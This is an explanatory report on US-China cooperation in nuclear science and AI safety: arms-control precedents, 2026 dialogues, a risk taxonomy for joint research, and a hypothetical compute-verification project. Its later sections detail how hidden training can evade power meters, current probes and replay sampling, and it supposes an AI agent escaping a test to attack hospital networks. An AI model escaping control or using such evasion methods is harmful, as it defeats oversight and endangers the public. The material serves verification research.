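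The exchange ended the next year amid allegations of Chinese espionage. On 25 May 1999 a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, published a declassified version of its report, which all nine members, from both parties, had approved. The Cox report alleged that China had stolen design information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. It also described scientific visits and exchanges as opportunities for Chinese intelligence. China denied the charges. The report was probably not the only reason the exchange stopped. Less than three weeks before its publication, American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which had already led Beijing to suspend other arms control talks.

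The best-known critique came from Stanford University in December 1999. Its contributors included Michael May, a former director of Livermore, and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. They found factual errors, inflammatory language and unsupported conclusions. They objected in particular to the claim that stolen information had put Chinese weapons design on a par with American design. A country that knows a warhead's dimensions still needs test data, materials and manufacturing skill to build it.

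American intelligence agencies took a position between the two. In a damage assessment published in April 1999, they concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its weapons programme. But they could not separate the contribution of espionage from that of open publications, scientific contacts and China's own research.

There is little public evidence that the exchange caused the losses. The document that first alarmed American officials contained details of the W-88 warhead and was dated 1988, six years before the exchange began. The committee also alleged thefts in the mid-1990s, so the timing does not rule out losses through later contacts. The main suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty in September 2000 to one count of mishandling restricted data. Prosecutors never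 charged him with spying for China, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

The allegations still ended contacts that officials had approved in advance. Cooperation on civilian nuclear security later resumed, and a training centre that the two countries built together opened in Beijing in 2016. The broader exchange between the weapons laboratories did not return in its earlier form.

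### A British laser in Moscow and American locks on weapons

An earlier and much simpler test of a rival's claim took place in Moscow in 1969. Soviet physicists at the Kurchatov Institute had reported that their T-3 tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic device for fusion research, could heat electrons to about ten million degrees. Many Western scientists suspected a measurement error, so Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet work, invited a team from the Culham Laboratory in England to check.

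The British brought several tonnes of their own equipment, including a laser. They fired it into the hot gas and measured the wavelengths of the light scattered by the electrons. Faster electrons spread the light over a wider range of wavelengths, so the width of that range gives the temperature. The results confirmed the Soviet claim, and Western laboratories soon began building tokamaks.

In this case the visitors' own instrument was enough, and no information barrier was needed, because the fusion research was already open and the Soviet scientists wanted the world to see the result. Hosts that want a result confirmed will often allow inspections that more secretive hosts would refuse.

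The United States also had a reason to help the Soviet Union with the electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks at an arms control symposium in Michigan. According to later accounts, he did so partly to let the Soviet Union know about them. The disclosure on record covers the idea of the locks and their purpose. A detailed design would have been more useful to Soviet engineers, but it might have helped someone defeat the locks on American weapons. It is unclear how far the speech influenced Soviet practice.

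## American and Chinese cooperation on AI safety

As of the end of 2026, American and Chinese scientists write papers on AI safety together and meet in unofficial dialogues. Their governments have agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of the official arrangements they have announced provides for joint research like the ISTC's projects, which had a shared work plan, named staff and payment for results.

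AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by testing whether a model will help someone make a weapon or evade its operators' control. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which countries can cooperate on it. They can coordinate, by acknowledging shared views or pursuing common goals separately, or collaborate, by doing the work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed a statement in Seoul in 2024, while the American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested a model jointly.

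Coordination through talks and notifications is easier to agree on than joint research because neither side has to let the other's scientists into its laboratories. Without that access, however, neither side can check much of what the other tells it.

### Joint papers and unofficial dialogues

Most of the collaboration is between academics. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures don't cover the years in which governments began to treat AI as a security issue. Most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

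A joint paper is weak evidence about relations between the two governments. Researchers usually choose the subject themselves, and they need no American export licence if the work counts as fundamental research. Neither government inspects the work. Joint papers are therefore easy to start, but the researchers have no official agreement to rely on if a dispute arises.

The main science agreement between the two governments does not fill this gap. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979, and their successors generally renewed it every five years until 2023, when some American politicians objected that it was helping China's military. After two short extensions, it lapsed in August 2024. In December the governments signed a narrower version, which runs until 2029 and adds terms on researchers' safety and reciprocal data sharing. This version covers only basic research and excludes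 critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. University scientists can publish together without the agreement, but an American agency that wanted to pay for joint work on AI safety would probably need a separate one.

Track II dialogues, in which the experts do not represent their governments, have gone further into technical matters. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award for computer science. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, the participants called for research on how to verify claims about AI systems. They could recommend measures that officials could not yet endorse, but they had no authority to commit a government.

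The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run another dialogue, on AI and national security, since 2019. The Tsinghua centre is on the Pentagon's 1286 list. Its staff can still talk to Americans, but the Pentagon would need a waiver to fund any joint research planned through the talks.

### Why earlier official talks lapsed

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Technology officials from the White House and State Department led the American delegation, while the head of the North America department at China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides seem to have expected to discuss different things. They planned further meetings, but the Biden administration left office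 without holding one.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did reach one agreement that year, in November, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to show the other how its command system worked.

Beijing has also broken off talks with Washington over unrelated disputes. It suspended climate talks and several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI dialogue could end the same way, however useful its technical work.

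Even an existing channel may not work in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way, because an incident serious enough to report might also make one side refuse to talk.

### The dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

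The current dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. On 24 September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN.

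Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House's account (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

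Putting the dialogue under trade officials has advantages, since both leaders listen to them and they can discuss access to AI chips, which China cares about a great deal. But these officials do not run the bodies that test AI models. The AI dialogue could also collapse if the trade talks do, and the current trade truce expires in January. The Chinese foreign ministry seems to have little to do with the arrangement. When a journalist asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet, the ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

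Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

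A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks on its own, escaped from an American company's test and started breaking into Chinese hospital networks, the company might know hours before Washington did. It would need to know whether to report the escape and to whom. American officials would then have to decide how much to tell Beijing. If they described the agent's methods, Chinese engineers could block it sooner but would also learn how to attack similar networks. If they said nothing, China might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

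China would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. It could check the damage to its own hospitals, but it could not tell from that damage whether the agent had escaped by accident. The channel can therefore speed up a response and provide an innocent explanation early, but it cannot prove that the explanation is true.

### The meetings in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to China's account of the meeting, both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

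Bessent made the most specific claim about the meeting when he told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

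Even a written understanding of this kind would be very hard to verify. The governments would have to define a major action and decide how much human involvement is enough. An officer who spends an hour reviewing a target and one who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds are both involved, and the resulting strikes would look the same from outside.

On the same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a notable change, since he had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. But he did not say what the guardrails would require or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

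The AI dialogue was due to be held separately. UDN reports that the governments had confirmed a date of 27 November, and a Caixin opinion article published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the meeting as due that month. It is not clear whether the meeting took place or, if so, what it produced.

If the two governments exchange testing practices, it will be the closest they have come to technical cooperation on AI safety. The exchange could still amount to very little if officials only share documents that both governments have already published. They might instead explain how they test a model for dangerous abilities, which would be much more useful and much more sensitive.

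### Which research carries the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to tell such cases apart. They identify four risks of joint work on AI safety and use them to assess four areas of research proposed for international cooperation.

One risk is that the work advances the frontier of AI capabilities for everyone, because safety and capability often improve together. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kind of answers people rate highly, can make the model both better behaved and more useful. A country that hoped to reach a new capability alone would lose by sharing such a method.

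Cooperation may also improve a rival's capabilities more than one's own, which is a greater concern for the country in the lead. The rival can gain from the results of the research or from the knowledge and equipment that the partners share along the way. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, founded in 1998, shows how hard it can be to tell which country gained more. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, but in 2015 a team at the laboratory also introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research everywhere.

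Joint work could also expose secrets, including some that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers studying whether an AI system could shut down a power grid may need to know the grid's weaknesses, which no government wants to reveal to a rival.

Finally, cooperation can give a partner an opening for sabotage. Someone could put a backdoor (a hidden means of access or control) into software that both sides use. A partner could also misuse computers that the other side provided for safety research.

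The table summarises how these risks apply in each area.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Differential gain | Exposure of secrets | Openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely when it only confirms known claims | Small on the same condition | Chip designs or data-centre security | A hidden flaw that lets a cheat pass |
| Protocols | Unlikely, as they record existing knowledge | Small where both sides know the subject | Avoidable by choosing suitable topics | No access to systems, but countries may skew the rules |
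| Infrastructure | Possible, as tools have many uses | Possible, though partners may notice | Details of existing national systems | Backdoors and misuse of shared computers |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Methods for drawing out a model's abilities | Serious for weapons and cyber tests | Access to models and test systems |

#### Verification and protocols

Verification research is the search for ways to confirm claims about AI systems and the computers that run them. A developer might claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset, or used no more than a certain amount of computing power. An inspector who only has to confirm such a claim learns little else, and may learn far less than one who has to find out what the dataset contains. This is the main reason Bucknall and colleagues consider the area relatively safe. A method for measuring how much computing power a training run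 used probably would not help anyone build a better model.

Each side is also more likely to trust a checking method that it helped to design. American and Soviet scientists had a similar reason to measure nuclear explosions together. However, a partner could build in a flaw that let it cheat and still pass the check. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. This should help most with software that anyone can run and least with a custom chip.

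Some cooperation on verification could expose sensitive information. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, may uncover properties of the system that its developer did not know about. Work on chips that report their own use may require detailed knowledge of existing hardware. An inspector who visits a data centre to count processors could also see how the owner protects the building. Most of these techniques are immature, so cooperation would begin with research rather than a working inspection system.

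Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as rules for what a developer should do when a model passes a danger threshold. They seem safer still, because they mostly record what both sides already know. Each side also has something to contribute, as Western developers have published safety frameworks and a Chinese government think-tank has organised voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round.

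Standards can cause harm. A country may push for rules that favour its own companies, and negotiators may weaken the science to reach a deal. Rules for protecting model weights would need particular care, because discussing how to protect them can reveal weaknesses in existing security.

Incident reporting also falls under protocols. Bucknall and colleagues argue that countries need a common definition of an AI incident, and that a reporting standard should specify which incidents to report, what information to share and who should receive it. The two governments have not yet published any of these details for their new channel. Agreeing on them would be a useful first project, and neither side would have to show the other a model.

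#### Infrastructure and evaluations

Infrastructure means the computers, software and other systems that researchers use. Software that runs thousands of safety experiments can often run as many capability experiments with few changes. Bucknall and colleagues think shared use limits any secret advantage, because partners can see what happens on a shared system. That holds for a jointly run computer cluster, but a partner can copy software and use it at home, where the others can't see how it is used.

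A shared cluster could also fall under the new American licensing rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies, depending on who used it and how much.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. To find out whether a model could help design a weapon, a tester has to draw out its best performance, and the methods for doing so can be valuable beyond the test. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability may also show a developer who wants that ability how close the model is to having it.

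The questions in tests of biological, nuclear or cyber abilities may themselves contain secrets, but those in a test for false or biased answers usually do not. The two countries could jointly build a test of whether a model gives false medical advice in English and Chinese, and each could learn from the other's language experts. Running a joint test on an unreleased model would be much riskier, because the foreign testers might need access to the model and the computers around it.

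#### How far the ranking can guide a decision

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols pose fewer difficulties than infrastructure and evaluations, but do not say that countries should avoid those last two areas. Their ranking is a judgement based on technical arguments, examples and contact with experts. They did not measure how much joint projects improved anyone's models or count the secrets that partners disclosed. They also did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so the safest work might also achieve the least.

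Two of the contributors, including joint first author Saad Siddiqui, worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They therefore knew unusually well what Chinese and Western scientists are willing to discuss, but they also had an interest in finding suitable topics.

Risk seems to vary more within each area than between areas. Work on the internal design of a monitoring chip would probably expose more than a joint test for false medical advice, even though the chip work belongs to the safer half of the ranking and the test to the riskier half. A government should therefore assess each project against the four risks, and not approve one just because its title includes the word "verification".

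Researchers could test whether the results of a joint safety project also help engineers improve AI capabilities. They might give the results to one team, withhold them from a similar team, and compare how quickly each improved a model. This would provide some evidence, but it would not show whether a government would later misuse what its scientists had learned.

### The dispute over helping a rival

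Analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have warned that technical help with safety could speed up China's AI development. This is a warning about differential gain. If a company is holding back a powerful model because it behaves unpredictably, a partner that solves the problem also helps the company sell the model or supply it to the army. The worry is strongest for unpublished methods from the leading American laboratories, and much weaker for a shared definition of an incident or for research that would have been published anyway.

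Refusing to help is also risky, because Americans would be among the victims if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model that could spread across the internet. Whether to share a particular method depends on how much it would reduce that danger and how much it would add to capabilities that China could use against the United States. Nobody has good figures for either, and people who disagree about cooperation often disagree about which danger is nearer.

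Bessent puts more weight on preserving the American lead. After the Shenzhen meeting he said that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. He also wants the two countries to exchange testing practices. These aims are compatible if the exchange is mostly limited to protocols, such as which abilities to test for and when, but they would be harder to reconcile if American testers had to explain their best methods for drawing out a model's abilities.

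Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the American and Chinese governments should go beyond warnings and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required similar tests, companies in either would have less reason to skip them for fear of falling behind a foreign competitor. But the main examples of joint testing come from friendly governments. The United States and Britain tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, and the international network of AI safety institutes that ran a pilot test that year did not include China. Allies can share sensitive questions and model access on terms that rivals probably would not accept.

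Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, told a meeting in Paris in February 2025 that worsening political relations between China and the United States were hampering efforts to manage AI's risks. After the Shenzhen meeting, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said in Global Times that officials should now put the two presidents' understandings into practice. Global Times is a state newspaper, so its choice of experts tends to reflect government policy, but Chinese scientists have also signed detailed statements about AI's dangers alongside Western colleagues.

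Many people in China also suspect that American concern about safety is part of an effort to contain their country. New American restrictions on advanced chips and remote computing took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restrictions, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. To Beijing, an American proposal to inspect data centres could be a sincere attempt to verify a safety agreement, a way to count chips before imposing the next restrictions, or both. Chinese officials would have reason to insist on limits to how Washington could use the information.

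American suspicion has grown over distillation, the technique of training one model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 American officials accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American models. Distillation can save a developer much of the work of producing good training material. Developers also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, so the dispute is about using another company's model without permission.

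Anthropic, an American AI company, had made a similar accusation in February. It said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the accusation is hard for outsiders to check because it is based largely on Anthropic's own records.

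The accusations are relevant to joint testing because a safety tester also sends a model many varied questions and keeps the answers. A Chinese institute that tested an American model could pass those answers to a Chinese developer. The American company could limit the number of questions. It could also run the tests itself and share only the scores, but the Chinese institute would then have to trust them.

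If the accusations are true, they also weaken the case for refusing all cooperation. The Chinese companies would have obtained the answers through ordinary online accounts, without a joint project or official agreement. A developer that copies a model's abilities this way may not copy its safeguards, which would give Americans another reason to care how Chinese companies test what they release.

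## What a project contract for AI safety research could verify

Measuring how much computing an AI developer has used would be a sensible subject for a first joint American-Chinese project, because verification research is among the safer areas for rivals to share. The ISTC contract is a starting point, although it was written with nuclear physicists in mind.

In a hypothetical project modelled on that contract, six researchers from an American university and six from a Chinese one spend a year testing whether an outsider can establish how much computing a training run used. They rent 256 processors for 90 days from a university in Switzerland, which also holds the money and acts as the science centre. One team takes an openly released language model and trains it further on public text. The team declares how many operations the training took, but on some days it also runs hidden work or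 falsifies its records. The other team tries to detect the cheating from meters, logs and samples of the work. The teams swap roles every 15 days.

The cheating team gives the Swiss university a sealed record of what it actually ran each day. The university opens the record after the other team has answered, so the researchers can score the method against information that a real inspector would never have.

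### The contract, clause by clause

#### Purpose and work plan

The contract limits the project to measuring computing use, with one named model and a listed set of texts. The Swiss university can check the model and text files against the public versions by comparing their hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. But it cannot check what either country will do with the results, and a team that learns how to evade the meters could use the same methods to hide training at home.

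The contract also has to define which operations count, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of an operator who declares 10²⁵ operations for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Unless the contract specifies which figure to report, one honest team could report 50% more operations than another for the same run.

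The work plan lists each training run, its dates and the reports due, and divides the computing time into six blocks of 15 days. The Swiss university opens a new block only when both teams have accepted the report on the previous one. Logs can show whether the runs happened on schedule, but nobody can check how hard a team tried to cheat. A team might save its best trick for a real agreement, which would make the meters look more reliable than they are. Prizes for outsiders who find ways to cheat the meters would reduce this problem.

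#### Staff

The contract names all 12 researchers and anyone else who can touch the machines. The ISTC's threshold of 10 per cent of a person's time would be too loose here, because a visitor could learn a useful technique in a day. The Swiss university can check passports, published papers and employers' websites, and its door records show who came and when. The university cannot reliably discover a secret second job or what a researcher tells colleagues at home.

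#### Location and equipment

Because neither rival keeps secrets in the Swiss building, inspectors can enter the whole computer hall at any hour. Russian institutes, by contrast, were allowed 20 days' notice and could keep some rooms closed. Inspecting the hall can't show whether the same researchers are doing related work in Beijing or California.

Inspectors count the processors, record the serial numbers and seal the cabinets. These checks give good evidence of how much hardware the project has, but inspectors would struggle to find a flaw deliberately built into a processor or meter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

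The teams agree in advance which instruments to use and how finely they may measure. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. Under the treaty, countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the country being observed may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

#### Access and publication

Both teams can read the meters and logs, and files leave the site only through one monitored connection. Guards could still miss a memory card that can hold the model, but that would matter little because the model is already public. A clever training method is more valuable, and a researcher can memorise it and take it home.

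The researchers publish their code, measurements and failures, and neither government can veto a paper. With a veto, the project might lose its exemption from American export rules. During the project, the Swiss university publishes hashes of the raw data so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered the released files. Outsiders still cannot tell whether a team noticed a way to get around the meters and left it out of the paper.

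#### Termination

Either team can leave on 30 days' notice, and the Swiss university can switch off the processors at once if it finds a serious breach. Each side receives copies of all the records as the work proceeds, so a political quarrel cannot cut either side off from the data, as one did with the notebooks in Wuhan.

The Department of Energy contract allowed the American laboratory to suspend a project if an act of government made the work impossible. A joint American and Chinese project would probably need that clause, since a new export rule or a refused visa could suddenly stop the work. The contract also kept an institute liable for fraud after the laboratory had accepted its work. In an AI safety project, a court might recover some money, but nobody could prove that a team had deleted every copy of a file.

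### What 256 processors could do in 90 days

Suppose each processor can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, and training uses 40 per cent of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

256 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 4. The project's total is roughly 0.16 per cent of that. At the same rate, the 256 processors would need about 155 years to reach Grok 4's total.

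This conclusion holds even if the teams are dishonest about the 40 per cent. Processors running at full speed for all 90 days would perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Simpler 8-bit arithmetic might double that to 4 × 10²⁴, which is still less than 1 per cent of the Grok 4 estimate. Inspectors who can count processors and days can therefore rule out training a frontier model from scratch at the site.

They cannot rule out training a smaller one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The project's total operations would be enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.9 trillion tokens, which is close to the size and training data of the largest Llama 2 model, released by Meta in 2023.

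The limit is even less useful against fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 70 minutes on the project's machines. A team could use that time to adapt an open model to military documents, but it would have little reason to risk this in Switzerland because it could rent or borrow enough processors at home.

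Work at home would be very hard to detect from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s. At that rate, 256 processors need about a quarter of a megawatt. Sales records don't make up for this, because Epoch AI had traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing, inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden sites before they lose the ability to monitor declared ones.

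### How well the technical checks work

Researchers have tested some of the tools the project would need, mostly on single processors. Others are still designs.

| Check | Shown so far | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter | A loose limit on hidden computing, on single A100 processors | A limit for a whole site |
| Current probe | Tells training from other work on one H200 | Many processors training one model |
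| Signed logs | A prototype for small models of tables and images | Safety if someone takes over the signing system |
| Re-running samples | Procedures for replaying parts of a training run | Catching work designed to fool the replay |
| Secure enclave | A pilot with a British government institute | Resistance to a state's hackers |
| Network gateway | A detailed design | A working device |
| Inspectors | Long use in arms control | Knowing what a chip is computing |

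#### Meters and probes

It is difficult to measure computing with a power meter, because some operations use much more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that Nvidia A100 processors used between about 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the number format. Even within 16-bit arithmetic, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two depending on the values being multiplied.

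An operator can therefore do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for other work. Kimpson and colleagues built a run that used the same energy as one with no hidden work, but hid extra work equal to 41 per cent of what the processor could have done at full speed in the declared format. They calculated that in the worst case a meter could fail to detect hidden work equal to 116 per cent of that amount. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work can use a faster format.

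The worst case occurs when declared work takes up about 42 per cent of the machine's capacity, close to the 40 per cent declared in the invented project. At that level, the A100's speed alone would limit hidden work to 120 per cent of capacity. By the same formula, adding the meter lowers the limit to about 111 per cent, a reduction that hardly seems worth the effort.

The meter is more useful when combined with other evidence. If inspectors re-run the declared work on their own hardware to learn how much energy it should have taken, and also know the processor's clock speed, the limit falls to 34 per cent. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 100 per cent, and no deployable method exists for determining that speed. Further assumptions, mainly that the hidden work resembles real AI computing, bring the limit down to about 6 per cent. Nobody has worked out the equivalent figures for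 a whole data centre.

A faster instrument can identify the kind of work a processor is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished between training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Training is recognisable because the power draw dips briefly when the processor periodically pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the model.

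They then disguised the training in four ways. Software prepared for other disguises still detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the four. The fourth mixed small updates to a few added parameters with ordinary use of the model. The software detected this 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule that looked for the dip. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

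A processor's own sensors are cheaper to use than a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to look for hidden training, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) puts their accuracy at 98 per cent across nine types of processor. But the operator's software reports the readings and could replay old ones, so there is good reason to pay for the probe.

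Kimpson tested a different method that needs no examples of cheating. He recorded the current while an H200 did permitted work, then set a monitor to raise an alarm whenever later readings looked different. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The model was small, with 168 million parameters.

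The method depends heavily on an honest first recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. The monitor still detected ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training did not reveal the problem. In the Swiss project, inspectors would have to make the recordings themselves, on software that both teams had examined.

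Probes also have a more basic limit. They are good at detecting training when a processor should be idle or only running a trained model, but the project's declared work is itself training. A probe might show that a team ran the machines overnight when the plan had them idle, but it would be much less help in showing that a permitted run used the declared model and data.

#### Logs and repeated samples

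For an inspector to check the content of a training run, the team has to keep records that it cannot later change. *SciCheck (2026)* describes one way to do this. The team divides the training into short segments and saves the model's state at the start and end of each. It publishes a hash covering all the saved files before a random draw decides which segments the inspector will examine. For each selected segment, the inspector loads the starting state, repeats the training and compares the result with the saved end state.

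In the Swiss project, 90 days gives 2,160 one-hour segments. Repeating 100 of them, chosen at random, would add less than 5 per cent to the computing bill. This sampling would detect large falsifications much more reliably than small ones. If the team had falsified 108 hours, the inspector would have a better than 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. The chance would be about 65 per cent with 22 false hours and under 5 per cent with only one.

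Large training runs spread calculations over many processors, and tiny differences in rounding add up. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems (2026)* warns that even an honest repeat would not match the original exactly, so a different hash does not prove cheating. Inspectors have to allow some difference, and a cheat can try to stay within it. *OVIG (2026)* sets the allowance from measurements of harmless variation. Mathematical proofs of the whole computation would avoid the problem, but they still require too much computing power for routine use on large models.

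Software can also sign a record of the training as it happens. *AIBoMGen (2026)* presents a working prototype that records hashes of the data, settings and finished model, though only for fairly simple models that classify images or analyse tables. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the system signed it, but the record may have been false from the start if an attacker controls the signing system.

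Even a perfect replay confirms only that the declared work took place. The team could have run something else on the same processors in the remaining time, so the project would need to combine the samples with meters and probes.

#### Enclaves, gateways and inspectors

Inspectors can look at an open model's files, but a company would not allow that with a secret model. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, could let inspectors test the model without seeing it. Both sides first examine the testing program, then send it their encrypted data. The hardware runs the program and signs the result, much as an information barrier shows a green or red light.

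*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built such features or announced plans to. The UK AI Security Institute has tried them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. All three took part willingly, so the pilot is little evidence of how the hardware would hold up against a hostile government. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Either China would also have to trust processors designed by an American company, or the United States would have to trust processors designed by Huawei.

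Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring a data centre's connections instead. Their gateway would take a hash of everything that enters or leaves, and inspectors could later ask to check a sample against the original data. By their calculation, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record if one in 1,000 were false. The operator could watch the cable that carries the hashes to make sure nothing else leaked out. The gateway would make it hard to smuggle the results of hidden work out over the network, though it would not stop the work itself.

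Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Their design is for sites with 100,000 or more processors, so a site with 256 processors and very little traffic would be an easy place to try it.

The gateway works only if someone guards the building, since a hidden radio or a second cable would bypass it. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, who need no new technology. Inspectors can count processors, check seals and notice an unfamiliar cable, though they cannot tell by looking at a chip what it is calculating. They can also interview staff. A protected way to report cheating might produce evidence that no meter could, but how often it would do so depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

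### Where the old contract fits badly

The ISTC could influence Russian physicists because their own institutes had stopped paying them properly. AI researchers have many other possible employers, and someone on a company salary would barely notice a delayed grant. The Swiss contract therefore relies more on access to the machines. The project uses about 553,000 processor-hours, which would cost $1.7 million at an assumed $3 an hour, a substantial sum for 12 academics. Withholding the next 15 days of computing might worry them more than withholding their pay, but it would not worry a large AI company.

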